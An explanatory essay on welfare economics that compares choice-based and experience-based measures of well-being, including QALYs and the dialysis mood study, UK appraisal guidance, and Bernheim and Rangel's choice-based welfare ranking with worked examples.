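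A shopper who buys crisps every day and rates them mediocre might have an oversensitive dopamine system. Or she might have forgotten how mediocre they were, or want something to do with her hands during meetings. To make the first explanation plausible, a researcher would need to show at least that she expects not to enjoy the crisps, that seeing the packet triggers an urge to buy them, and that the urge persists when she has no other reason to buy them.

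Benjamin and colleagues looked for a milder conflict of this kind. They asked many of their respondents which option they would want themselves to choose, and 28 per cent of the time it wasn't the one they expected to choose. Some of these people may have expected to give in to temptation. But when the economists left out the cases where the two answers differed, purpose, family and the other goals still helped to explain the remaining choices, so weak self-control can't account for the whole gap between choice and expected happiness.

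### Kahneman's change of mind

Kahneman, who had led the revival of experienced utility, came to doubt that people were trying to maximise it. In an interview with the writer Sam Harris, *Thinking about Thinking* (2011), he said he used to believe that only experienced happiness mattered, and that life satisfaction was just a fallible estimate of it. He gave up this view because people seemed to care much more about achieving their goals than about feeling happy, and he thought no definition of well-being could ignore those goals.

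Kahneman repeated the point seven years later in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018). Cowen asked why people don't spend more time with friends if they enjoy it so much. Kahneman replied that people want to maximise "their satisfaction with themselves and with their lives", which leads them in completely different directions. He said this was one reason he had left the field.

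The surveys support him up to a point. The Denver patients' choices conflicted with their expected life satisfaction 11 per cent of the time, and with their answers to each of two questions about happiness 17 per cent of the time. The medical students' rankings were also closer to their expected life satisfaction than to their expected happiness. But the students gave far more weight to prestige and to their partners than life satisfaction would justify, so life satisfaction was not their only aim either.

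Kahneman kept both life satisfaction and felt happiness as standards of well-being. He asked Harris to consider two people who are equally satisfied with their lives, one of whom is almost always smiling while the other is mostly miserable. It would be odd to say they are doing equally well.

Kahneman saw two ways to bring the standards together, and liked neither. People could make happiness their main goal and be satisfied with their lives to the extent that they achieved it, but they would have to abandon their other goals. Alternatively, analysts could adjust the value of each moment to fit people's judgements of whole lives. If people thought a life with more beauty in it was better, a moment of delight in a painting would count for more than the person's own rating of it. But he admitted that analysts would then be overruling people about how happy they are at that moment.

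### Finding the cause of a gap

A measured gap between choice and enjoyment doesn't by itself show that anyone has made a mistake. A researcher with the casino's entry records and a mood rating from each visitor would find the same gap for Dan, Maria and Leo, even though Maria made no mistake and something went wrong for the other two. The researcher would therefore misjudge at least one of them whether she counted all three choices as mistakes or trusted them all.

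She could learn more by asking them, before they went in, how much they expected to enjoy the evening. Only Dan would expect to enjoy it more than staying at home. She could then ask Maria and Leo whether they wanted to be people who made this choice, and Leo would probably say no. The answers to either question could mislead her, because people invent reasons for what they have already decided to do, and one choice can have several causes. Leo might tell her, and even believe, that he was there to see his friends.

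The cause is even harder to identify when choosing changes how people feel about the result, as it did for the man who would have been happier if someone else had removed his sweets. In a similar example from Bernheim, a man splits a sum of money equally with a partner because he would feel guilty keeping it all. He might be happier if someone else gave him all of it, but he may never hand over the decision, because he would feel guilty about that too.

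*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* proposes solving this problem by combining the two kinds of evidence. Researchers would use people's reports to describe the states of mind each outcome produces, including guilt, and then use choices to find out which of those states people prefer. This could work for the man with the money, if he can report his guilt accurately. It seems less suited to Maria's case, because she went to the casino to give her brother a better evening, whatever it did to her own state of mind.

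## Should policy go by how people feel or by what they prefer?

Researchers can ask Maria and Leo why they went to the casino, but a health service has to put a single value on relieving an illness for thousands of people, most of whom it will never interview. It can base that value on what people would give up to avoid the illness, or on how people feel when they have it. Economists have debated this choice mostly in health, where the two approaches can give very different values for the same treatment.

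### Putting a number on an illness

Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in poorer health counts for less, according to a weight that is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 amount to seven QALYs. A treatment can add QALYs by lengthening life or by improving it, so economists can compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement.

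The weights usually come from imaginary choices. In the time trade-off, an interviewer asks someone to imagine living ten more years with, for example, a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. The person then says how many of those years they would give up to spend the rest in full health. Someone who would give up three values seven healthy years as much as ten with a colostomy, so the weight is 7/10, or 0.7. In another method, the standard gamble, the interviewer offers an imaginary cure that might kill the patient. Someone who would accept at most a 30 per cent risk of death also gives the colostomy a weight of 0.7.

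Both methods measure decision utility, and interviewers can question either patients or healthy members of the public. Kahneman (2008), in *QALYs versus Experience*, argues that the public's answers mainly measure fear. A sighted person asked about blindness isn't experiencing it, so the answer shows how frightening the idea is.

Patients tend to be less pessimistic about their condition than healthy people are. In a 1978 comparison, people on dialysis for kidney failure rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

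### The moods of dialysis patients

Healthy people might exaggerate how bad dialysis is, or patients might understate it. To find out, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, ran the experience sampling study that Kahneman and Krueger cite as evidence of adaptation. They recruited 49 patients who spent about three hours, three times a week, connected to a machine that filtered their blood. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education.

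For a week, the researchers prompted participants at a random moment in each 90-minute or two-hour period of the day to rate the mood they had just been in, from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant). Patients answered 39 times on average and healthy participants 43 times. At the end of the week, the researchers asked both groups to recall their moods and to imagine how they would feel in other circumstances.

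| Average mood, from −2 to +2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Estimated for a typical week | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

Healthy participants thought dialysis would lower their average mood by about one point, from 0.67 to −0.38. The recorded difference between the groups was only 0.13 and not statistically significant. With only 49 pairs, the results are compatible with a true difference of about 0.3, but even that would be less than a third of what healthy people expected. They were also wrong about whether a dialysis patient's average mood would be pleasant or unpleasant, which people usually predict correctly.

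The patients recalled their week accurately, so there is little sign that they were overstating their happiness. However, even after years of living with a disease, they apparently overestimated how much it affected their mood. They thought their mood would have averaged 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy participants recorded.

Only 35 per cent of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and the unhappiest might have refused. Riis and colleagues checked this by giving a short questionnaire to 126 of those who declined. Most answered, and rated their average mood at 0.74, about the same as the participants did. All the patients had been on dialysis for at least three months, so the study doesn't show how people feel in the first weeks.

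Patients could also have lowered their standard for what counts as a pleasant moment. Two of the researchers describe a test of this possibility in Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*. People with diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, including dandruff, a long commute and quadriplegia, on the same scale as their own illness. They did not use the scale differently from healthy people, but they ranked their own illness as less severe than healthy people did.

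### One treatment, three values

Suppose a new treatment costs £150,000 and gives a dialysis patient ten years of normal kidney function without extending the patient's life. The table shows the treatment's value based on the ratings from 1978 and the moods from 2005.

| Source of the weight | Weight for a year on dialysis | QALYs gained over ten years | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people's ratings | 0.39 | 6.1 | about £25,000 |
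| Patients' ratings | 0.56 | 4.4 | about £34,000 |
| Recorded moods | 0.84 | 1.6 | about £94,000 |

The last weight is the patients' average mood divided by the healthy participants' average mood (0.70/0.83). This sets a neutral mood at 0 and the healthy average at 1. It also assumes that the steps on the mood scale are equal and that the difference between the groups is real. If that difference was due to chance, the treatment has no benefit by this measure.

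In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the National Health Service should pay for. NICE (2026) has raised the cost it normally accepts to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. It would probably approve the imaginary treatment if it used either set of ratings, and reject it if it used mood.

### The case for experience

Supporters of experienced utility would say the last row is the most informative. Dolan and Kahneman (2008) argue in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health* that decision utility is unlikely to provide meaningful data about the utility of different experiences. A healthy person's wish to avoid dialysis depends on a forecast of what it would be like, and that forecast can be badly wrong. A health service that spends money according to such forecasts may relieve the conditions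 people dread most instead of the ones that make them most miserable.

The survey question makes the forecast worse. To answer it, people have to concentrate on the illness, which leads them to exaggerate how much it would matter, an error known as the focusing illusion. They also tend to imagine a patient who is thinking about being ill. Kahneman suggests that even paraplegia is in a sense part-time, because someone laughing at a joke or enjoying a meal may not be thinking about it. He gives a more trivial example from a study of drivers, in which the value of their cars correlated at 0.35 with how much pleasure they said the cars gave them, but not at all with how much they had enjoyed driving to work that morning.

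Chronic pain, depression and loud noise keep holding people's attention, and Kahneman names them as exceptions to adaptation. He thinks a government trying to reduce suffering should probably start with mental illness and chronic pain. He estimates that the tenth of the population who suffer most account for nearly 40 per cent of the time people spend in an unpleasant state. A health service that set its priorities by how patients feel would probably spend more on depression and chronic pain, and less on conditions that frighten healthy people but leave patients in a fairly good mood.

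Preferences about health can also be inconsistent. Loewenstein and Ubel describe an experiment in which people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80 per cent of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20 per cent died; with the second, 16 per cent died and 4 per cent survived with a complication such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. Over 90 per cent of people said they would rather have any one of the complications than die, yet most chose the first operation, despite its higher death rate. A health service seems to have little reason to defer to a preference that conflicts with what the same people say they want.

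Even people who have had a condition may disagree about how bad it is. Kahneman describes a study that found little difference in mood between people with a colostomy, people whose colostomy had been reversed and people who had never had one. But former patients remembered their time with a colostomy as terrible, and their answers to time trade-off questions implied twice as large a loss of quality of life as current patients' answers did.

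The evidence that patients value their health more highly than the public does is less consistent than the dialysis study might suggest. *Comparison of General Population, Patient, and Carer Utility Values* cites a meta-analysis in which patients and the public gave almost identical values to hypothetical conditions. Patients gave higher values when rating their own health, but lower ones in studies that used the time trade-off. In *Patient versus general population health state valuations*, people with back pain valued their health 0.098 points higher than the public did, a difference large enough to matter in practice. The gap did not grow with time in pain, as it should have if they were gradually adapting. Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that most such gaps come from researchers'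 methods. These doubts apply less to the dialysis study, which compared predicted and recorded moods on the same scale.

### What a good mood can leave out

Many patients on dialysis say they would give up over half of their remaining years for a cure, even though they seem to feel nearly as good as everyone else. Loewenstein and Ubel also asked people with colostomies to imagine that they had ten years to live. The median patient would have given up 18 months to have normal bowel function for the rest, which implies a weight of 0.85 for life with a colostomy. Yet these patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies.

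A supporter of experienced utility could reply that patients mispredict too. The dialysis patients thought good health would make them much happier than healthy people actually were, so their willingness to give up years of life might rest on the same mistake.

Loewenstein and Ubel report an experiment relevant to this reply. Participants thought about good and bad events in their own lives and whether their feelings had faded faster than they expected. In an earlier study, people rated the quality of life with paraplegia or an amputated leg more highly after a similar exercise. But in this experiment, the exercise did not significantly change how much time participants would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid paraplegia, a colostomy, an amputation or chronic pain. This suggests that they wanted to avoid these conditions for reasons besides mood. The result is not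 conclusive, because a short exercise may change people's answers about happiness without changing a long-held fear.

One likely reason is that illness restricts what people can do. A man who needs dialysis three times a week can't easily spend a month abroad. He may stop thinking about travel and be cheerful, but he still has fewer options. Loewenstein and Ubel connect this with the work of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge policies by people's "capabilities", roughly the valuable things they are able to do. If mood were the only standard, an increase in paraplegia might hardly count as a loss, and a government would have little reason to pay to prevent spinal injuries.

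People also want things other than states of mind, as Maria did when she kept her brother company. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, distinguishes how far someone has got what they prefer from the quality of their mental states. Adler adds that well-being surveys are poor evidence of whether people's preferences are satisfied, so a happiness score can't be used to measure that either.

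Loewenstein and his colleagues described patients who spent their last 30 days in intensive care, and asked people how much healthy life they would give up to make that month better. Three quarters would give up some in at least one case. The median amount was 8.3 months for a final month with less pain, more control over daily life, a say in treatment and support for the family. For just one of these improvements, it was more than seven months.

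A month of terrible pain might outweigh seven months of ordinary life, but better support for the family is much less likely to improve the patient's own feelings by that much in 30 days. People seem to care about how their lives end in a way that adding up moments doesn't capture. But these choices were also imaginary, and the question made people concentrate on the last month, so the figures probably exaggerate how much it matters to them.

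### Using both

Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that neither preferences nor measures of mood are an adequate guide to policy alone. Preferences contain errors that policy shouldn't repeat, and measures of mood leave out things that people have good reason to value. The two propose giving people accurate information about experience and then letting them decide how much experience matters.

A patient choosing a treatment would learn how people who had each option felt from day to day, but could still refuse the one that left people in better moods. For decisions that affect everyone, such as how to divide a health budget, Loewenstein and Ubel suggest assembling a random sample of citizens, who would hear from experts about people's actual experiences and then discuss what to do.

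Interviewers could try something similar in a time trade-off survey by showing people the results of the dialysis study before asking the question. Someone who would have given up six years out of ten because she expected constant misery might now give up two, while someone who would have given up six because she loves to travel would have no reason to change her answer.

This solution is attractive in principle, but information may not be enough to correct the errors. Loewenstein and Ubel acknowledge that nobody has found a way to make a healthy person appreciate what it is like to have adapted to a colostomy. People's decisions also depend on whether they hear about a treatment's risks or its benefits first, and they have resisted attempts to talk them out of the operation with the higher death rate.

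Kahneman also wants to keep both measures, but he doubts that survey respondents can combine them. He thinks the search for a single number is bound to fail because "there are multiple concepts of utility", with no obvious basis for trading one off against another. He would measure them separately and let policymakers make the difficult choices.

Separate figures for preferences and moods show officials where the two differ. If a treatment costs £25,000 per QALY based on the public's preferences and £94,000 based on patients' moods, most of the value the public sees in it must come from something other than mood, or be a mistake. Officials can then ask patients what they are unable to do. A single figure from well-informed respondents might be a better guide to the final decision, but it would hide this difference.

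### What official guidance uses

Health agencies mostly rely on preferences. In England, patients describe their own health on a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. NICE then converts their answers into a weight using the general public's preferences rather than the patients' own.

NICE has changed these weights. The new ones come from a version of the questionnaire with five levels of severity instead of three, and NICE's *Changes to cost effectiveness threshold* (2025) explains that they draw on the preferences of 1,200 people in the UK. The ABPI, the trade association for Britain's drug companies, reports in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (2026) that the change took effect in August 2026.

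The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, reports in *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* that the new weights are higher on average and closer together. Extra years of life in poor health therefore count for more, and improvements in health count for less. NICE found that the cost per QALY rises by an average of 59 per cent for treatments that don't lengthen life. That would raise the cost of a treatment from £25,000 per QALY to almost £40,000, more than NICE normally accepts, although the patients would feel no different.

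Agencies in several other countries also prefer the public's values, but *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* describes Swedish guidelines that favour the values of people who have the condition. The Swedish approach still doesn't measure experienced utility, because patients make time trade-offs or gambles instead of recording how they feel.

An influential American panel defended the use of public values in 1996. It argued that people with no stake in a particular illness are best placed to judge fairly how to share out resources, but it wanted those people to be "fully informed", which the healthy participants in the dialysis study plainly were not. Fairness is a good reason to let the public decide how much to spend on kidney disease compared with other things, but it doesn't make their guesses about life on dialysis more accurate. The debate is far from settled,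 and *Whom should we ask?* found arguments for one side or the other in 82 articles.

Outside health, the British government allows more use of reported well-being. Under its guide to assessing public spending, the *Green Book* (2026), officials start from market prices. Where these are missing or misleading, they can infer values from behaviour, for example by comparing house prices near a park with those farther away. They should use surveys of what people would pay only if they lack robust evidence from behaviour. The government's value for a QALY comes from such surveys.

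Officials can also use wellbeing valuation, which estimates how circumstances such as unemployment affect people's ratings of their life satisfaction. Its unit is the wellbeing year, or WELLBY, a change of one point on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. A project that raised the life satisfaction of 100 people by half a point for two years would produce 100 WELLBYs.

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) justifies the method partly on the ground that people mispredict what will make them happy. It asks officials to consider how long an effect will last, since people adapt to some changes but not to others, such as unemployment. It also warns against counting the same benefit twice. In June 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the Treasury planned to update this guidance. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, replied that the new Green Book had reaffirmed the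 importance of considering well-being (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

A WELLBY measures how people judge their lives as a whole, not how they feel from moment to moment, but adaptation causes much the same problem. Riis and colleagues also asked participants to rate their life satisfaction from −3 to +3. Patients averaged 1.1 and healthy people 1.3, again not a significant difference. Taken at face value, the gap is about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, so ten years of normal kidney function would be worth only about three WELLBYs.

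The Green Book avoids this result by having officials measure health effects in QALYs. Officials therefore value a cure for kidney failure by what the public would give up to avoid the disease, while they can value a scheme to reduce loneliness by how satisfied people are with their lives. If both need money from the same budget, part of the difference between their scores may come from the choice of measure.

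## Can choices define welfare when they contradict one another?

A health service that follows people's preferences has a problem when their choices conflict, as they did over the two operations for colon cancer. Officials could measure feelings instead, or try to work out what people would prefer if they reasoned without error. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose still using choices, but ranking options only where the choices agree.

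Bernheim wants to define welfare directly by choice and gives several possible reasons. Choices may be a good proxy for well-being, a general policy of respecting them may lead to better government, or they may deserve respect in their own right.

### Options and conditions

Bernheim and Rangel divide each choice situation into a menu of options and a set of conditions. Conditions are features of the setting that may affect a person's choice but that a policymaker has no reason to consider, such as the order of a list, the default option or the time of the decision.

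To tell the two apart, they ask what would stay the same if someone else made the decision. A red car is red whether a woman chooses it or an official chooses it for her, so colour belongs to the option. Whether she decides in the showroom or a day earlier concerns only her own choosing, so it is a condition.

The unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. "Never" covers every choice situation in the "welfare-relevant domain", which contains the choices the analyst has decided to count. If those choices are consistent, the ranking is the same as the one given by ordinary revealed preference.

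Suppose Anna has a snack at work every afternoon. Some days she orders it the day before, and other days she chooses it on the spot.

| Menu | Ordering the day before | Choosing on the spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit or cake | Fruit | Cake |
| Fruit or crisps | Fruit | Fruit |
| Cake or crisps | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit, cake or crisps | Fruit | Cake |

Anna never chooses crisps when she could have fruit or cake, so both rank above crisps. But she sometimes chooses fruit over cake and sometimes cake over fruit, so neither ranks above the other. A canteen that replaced her crisps with fruit or cake would make her better off, but we can't tell from the ranking whether replacing her cake with fruit would.

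This doesn't mean that fruit and cake are equally good for her. If they were, a slightly larger piece of cake would be better than the fruit, yet she might still order the fruit the day before.

### Why the ranking never goes in a circle

A ranking that put fruit above cake, cake above crisps and crisps above fruit would be useless, because an official could go on replacing Anna's snack with a higher-ranked one for ever. The unambiguous choice relation can't produce such a circle, as long as the domain includes a menu of all three snacks and Anna chooses something from it. If it did, she would never choose cake when fruit was available, crisps when cake was available, or fruit when crisps were available, so she would have to choose nothing from that menu.

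This holds even for someone whose choices between pairs go in a circle. Suppose a man chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, but chooses tea when offered all three. Tea ranks above coffee and coffee above juice, but tea and juice are unranked because he has chosen each when the other was available.

In 2016 Bernheim proved that the unambiguous choice relation is the only ranking that meets three requirements. The ranking must contain no circles, it must place x above y whenever the person never chooses y with x available, and it must never imply that the person could have improved on a choice that counts. The second requirement forces the ranking to include every comparison in the unambiguous choice relation, and the third prevents it from adding any others. If it also placed fruit above cake, for example, it would imply that Anna could have done better on the days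 she chose cake.

The third requirement is reasonable only if the analyst has already discarded every mistaken choice, so most of the difficulty lies in deciding which choices to discard.

### Present bias

If an analyst discards the choices Anna made on the spot, fruit ranks above cake. If the analyst discards her advance orders instead, cake ranks above fruit. Economists often describe reversals like hers as present bias, an extra preference for whatever happens now. In the usual model, a person at time t chooses the option that maximises

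u(c<sub>t</sub>) + β[δu(c<sub>t+1</sub>) + δ²u(c<sub>t+2</sub>) + …].

Here u(c) is the utility of what the person consumes in each period, and δ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay. β, between 0 and 1, is a further discount on all future periods.

Suppose β is 0.5 and, for simplicity, δ is 1. Cake adds 10 to Anna's utility on the day she eats it but lowers her utility by 6 the next day, when she feels sluggish.

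| | Day of eating | Next day | Value when choosing on the spot | Value when ordering the day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| Cake | 10 | −6 | 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 7 | 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 2 |
| Crisps | 4 | −3 | 4 − 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 | 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 0.5 |

When she chooses on the spot, only the sluggishness is in the future, so she halves only that. When she chooses the day before, both effects are in the future, so she halves them equally and prefers the fruit.

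Economists who use this model often treat β as an error and leave it out when they judge welfare. Fruit then scores 6, cake 4 and crisps 1. But Bernheim points out that the same choices fit other accounts. People may be happiest when they live in the moment and may think too abstractly when they plan ahead, in which case Anna's advance order is the mistake. Or she may have made two sincere judgements that differ. He also wonders whether economists side with the planner because they are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be more like them.

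The figures in the table can't show which of Anna's choices should count, because they were chosen to reproduce her behaviour and don't measure her feelings. Asking her doesn't help either. As Bernheim and Rangel note, if she answers in advance, she answers at a distance from the cake, and whether to trust choices made at a distance is the point in dispute.

Evidence from the brain could in principle rule out some explanations. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) discusses two accounts of why young people start smoking. In the first, they follow a consistent plan that takes the risk of addiction into account. In the second, cues such as the sight of a cigarette lead them to act against their long-term interests. Both accounts can predict the same smoking, response to expected price changes and stated wish to quit, but they imply different patterns in the brain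 signals that register whether an outcome was better or worse than expected.

Zhu argues that such measurements can inform a judgement about welfare only under four conditions:

1. There is good evidence that the signal measures what the model says it does.
2. The researchers have ruled out rival models with different implications for welfare, or openly acknowledged them.
3. They state and defend their standard of welfare.
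4. They explain how a policy could use the evidence fairly.

Existing studies of adolescent smokers do not meet the second condition. Even perfect measurements could not supply the standard in the third condition. A scan might show that the sight of the cake triggered Anna's choice, but someone would still have to argue that choices triggered in this way shouldn't count.

### Mistakes about the options

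American visitors to Britain are sometimes injured because they look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Almost everyone would call this a mistake, but explaining why without circular reasoning is hard. If a mistake is a choice that conflicts with what a person really wants, and we learn what they want from the choices that aren't mistakes, we can't identify their mistakes or their wants without already knowing the other.

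Bernheim avoids the circularity by defining a mistake without mentioning preferences. A choice is mistaken if the person's understanding of the options conflicts with the information available to them, and they would choose differently in a setting where they understood the options correctly. The walker acts as if the road were clear, and he waits when he notices the traffic. The man with the two toasters also makes a mistake, because he has forgotten the shock and would presumably use the other toaster if someone reminded him.

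Both parts of the definition are necessary. Suppose a woman picks a yellow box because she thinks it contains bananas, when it contains pears. She has misunderstood her options, but she has made a mistake only if she would have taken the red box of apples had she known. Her later regret isn't enough to show this, since she might say "I would have been happier with apples" simply because she has changed her mind. She would be identifying an error if she said "I forgot there were pears in this box".

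Bernheim would discard mistaken choices and defer to the rest. This policy of selective deference requires strong evidence that a choice was mistaken. In a well-known study of sales tax, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that shoppers bought less when price tags included the tax than when the shop added it at the till. They treated the choices made with the full price on display as correct. Bernheim objects that shoppers knew about the tax when the researchers questioned them on their way out. The new tags may have changed how shoppers felt about paying it, for example by making them think about giving money to the government. To discard the choices made without the new tags, the researchers would have had to show that shoppers did not think of the tax when choosing.

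An experiment on financial education by Bernheim and two colleagues came closer to meeting the standard. For example, a $10 investment that grows by 6 per cent a day for 15 days is worth almost the same as one that pays $24 after 15 days (10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 23.97). If a man would pay $12 for the first and $18 for the second, his choices conflict, but this alone doesn't show which is wrong. If he also fails a test on compound interest, there is good reason to discard the $12 valuation. He could then lose up to $6 by turning down the first investment when its price is between $12 and $18.

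The researchers used pairs like this to evaluate a lesson on compound interest. The lesson improved people's understanding, and would have looked like a success if judged only by test scores. It also moved their valuations in the expected direction, but it left them no better off overall because they responded to its motivational message rather than its substance and changed their valuations indiscriminately.

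To discard Anna's choice of cake under this standard, an analyst would have to show, for example, that seeing the cake makes her forget how she will feel the next day, and that she chooses the fruit when reminded. If she remembers and takes the cake anyway, her choice counts, and the analyst still cannot rank the fruit and the cake.

Bernheim accepts this because he doubts that there is always a single right answer. At a given moment, he writes, he might be troubled by a financial setback, happy about a success at work, enjoying a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall feeling that combines them. He thinks people combine such feelings only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that the weight they give to each can depend on the setting. Anna may give more weight to taste when she can see the cake, and more to the next day when she can't.

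Total utility requires a single number for each moment. If Bernheim is right, that number doesn't exist until someone asks a person for it. The numbers people give could still be useful, but two sincere and well-informed answers might differ without either being wrong. He considers this view the most plausible but doesn't claim it is proven.

It also affects his case for relying on choices instead of reports of happiness. If neither reveals an existing total, he argues, the better guide is the one people construct for the purpose at hand. A person choosing for herself and an official choosing on her behalf both want the option that is best for her.

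### When choosing brings guilt or pride

That argument assumes that an option is the same for a person whoever chooses it. The man who splits money with a partner to avoid guilt is a counterexample. An early version of *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* expresses his situation in a simple formula. His utility from option x is

u(x) − [v(most virtuous option available) − v(x)],

where u is how much he wants the option for itself and v is how virtuous it is. The part in brackets is his guilt.

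Suppose that keeping all the money has u = 10 and v = 0, and splitting it has u = 5 and v = 8. If he chooses to split it, he feels no guilt and gets 5. If he chooses to keep it all, he feels guilt of 8 and gets 10 − 8 = 2. If someone else gives him everything and he has no say, he gets 10. But if he asks for this, he feels the guilt again and gets only 2.

His choices are consistent and well informed, so Bernheim's test gives no reason to discard any of them. An official who copied them would split the money and leave him with 5 instead of 10.

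*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* reports an experiment by Bernheim, Kristy Kim and Dmitry Taubinsky that tested whether people are like this. Online, 2,800 people completed it in 2021, and the main analysis covers 2,365 of them. Each person made seven choices between a more equal and a less equal way of dividing money with a partner. In one, the options were $2 each, or $4 for the participant and nothing for the partner. In another part of the experiment, a computer imposed the same divisions. In both parts, participants rated each outcome from 1 to 5 for guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction.

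The economists first used people's choices to estimate how much weight people gave each feeling. They then applied these weights to the feelings people reported when the computer decided, and converted the results into dollars.

On average, a less equal division was worth $1.03 more to people when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. For a more equal division, the difference was $0.37. People therefore had an extra reason to share when they made the choice themselves. An official who relied on those choices would overestimate how many people were better off being given the more equal division, by 7 to just over 15 per cent depending on the amounts.

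The experiment also tested whether people reveal their real preference when they can avoid the decision. Some participants could take a fixed payment and leave without their partner ever knowing there had been a decision. Those who left still got less satisfaction from the payment than if the computer had assigned it to them, partly because they felt guilty about leaving.

Two checks make the results more credible. A separate group of about 200 people rated their feelings before choosing and gave similar answers, so participants probably weren't adjusting their ratings to justify their choices. The weights the economists estimated from decisions with a way out also accurately predicted choices without one. But the experiment involved only a few dollars, and the method assumes that people care only about their own states of mind.

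With larger decisions, having no choice can make things worse. In a 2025 survey, the same economists asked Americans about raising the penalty for withdrawing retirement savings early from 10 to 30 per cent, to help people resist temptation. 44.0 per cent said the higher penalty would make them better off if they could choose it themselves, but only 19.3 per cent said so if the government imposed it. People expected to feel much more anger and irritation if it was compulsory. A government that made the penalty compulsory because people were signing up for it could therefore harm many of those same people.

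Bernheim and Rangel treat who makes the decision as a condition, which an analyst can set aside when comparing the options. But if people care about who decides, their own choices no longer show what is best for them when someone else decides. This is a more basic problem for the unambiguous choice relation than conflicting choices are.

### How much the ranking leaves undecided

Many critics would say that a ranking which can't compare fruit with cake is of little use to a government. Bernheim replies that a partial answer is often enough. If the lowest price at which a man would sell a pair of football tickets varies from $50 to $60 depending on how someone asks, the tickets are worth between $50 and $60 to him. A scheme that provides them for $40 is worthwhile, one that costs $70 is not, and the ranking gives no answer only when the cost is between $50 and $60.

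The gap can be far wider when people plan over long periods. Bernheim and Rangel work out what their ranking implies for a person with present bias if every choice counts, including decisions made in many small steps. Suppose β is 0.95 for each day, a very mild bias, and two benefits both arrive in 30 days. Their formula ranks the larger benefit higher only if it is more than 1/0.95²⁹, or about 4.4, times as large as the smaller one, even though the larger one seems obviously better. For benefits a year away, it would have to be more than a hundred million times as large.

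This strange result comes from the word "never". Suppose that to get the larger benefit, Anna would have to resist a new temptation every day for a month. If she expected to give in, she might accept a guaranteed smaller benefit instead. She would then have chosen the smaller benefit when the larger one was available, and one such possible choice is enough to leave the two unranked. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their ranking may be informative about short delays but not about saving for retirement, unless the analyst discards some choices.

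The ranking did work well in one study of retirement saving. When American employers raise the default contribution to a pension plan, for example from 0 to 3 per cent of pay, many more workers contribute at the new rate. Workers behave as if changing the rate were an enormous amount of trouble, but they may only be procrastinating or not paying attention. Bernheim reports that which default is best depended surprisingly little on whether this apparent trouble was real. Only workers who change the rate go to the trouble, and they tend to be those for whom it is small, so total welfare changes little whether economists count the trouble in full or mostly ignore it.

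That result depends on facts particular to those workers. In general, if all choices count, the ranking can't show that a change in conditions alone makes anyone better off. Moving fruit to the front of a canteen might lead more people to choose it, but whether they benefit depends on which choices the analyst counts.

### Do value judgements come back?

Bernheim proposes relying on the choices people make when they understand their options. Imagine a man who knows little about finance and saves nothing for retirement. Advertisements showing happy pensioners on cruise ships would lead him to save 10 per cent of his income, though they would teach him nothing. After working through the decision with a neutral adviser, he would save 8 per cent, and he would prefer 10 per cent to nothing if those were the only options. An analyst who counts only the choices he makes after the advice can conclude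 that the advertisements make him better off, without needing her own opinion about how much people should save.

This is an advantage over declaring that people ought to save more. But the method works well here because the man lacks information that an adviser can give him. The healthy people who overestimated the misery of dialysis are a harder case, since information alone may not correct their error. It is only partly a factual question whether someone who has heard the facts understands the option well enough for their choice to count.

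Bernheim and Rangel also consider discarding choices for reasons that have little to do with misunderstanding. One option is to count only choices in which a person commits to a whole plan at once, and ignore decisions made in steps. If someone with present bias is dividing a sum of money over a lifetime, the best plan is then the one they would choose at the start. This rule makes the ranking much more informative, but largely by favoring the person's initial plan over their later choices, as economists do when they treat β as an error.

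Addiction is the hardest case. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel argued that addictive drugs damage a system in the brain that uses cues to forecast rewards. If so, choices made near those cues rest on faulty information, and an analyst could discard them. But when the casino's lights drew Leo in, he knew he wouldn't enjoy it, so he may not have misunderstood anything.

Bernheim and Rangel allow for such cases by suggesting that analysts could also consider impairments that stop people from carrying out their intentions. But Leo had one intention before he saw the lights and perhaps another afterwards. An analyst who says that Leo's brain stopped him from doing what he intended is siding with the earlier intention. Anna's advance order raises the same question of which intention should count.

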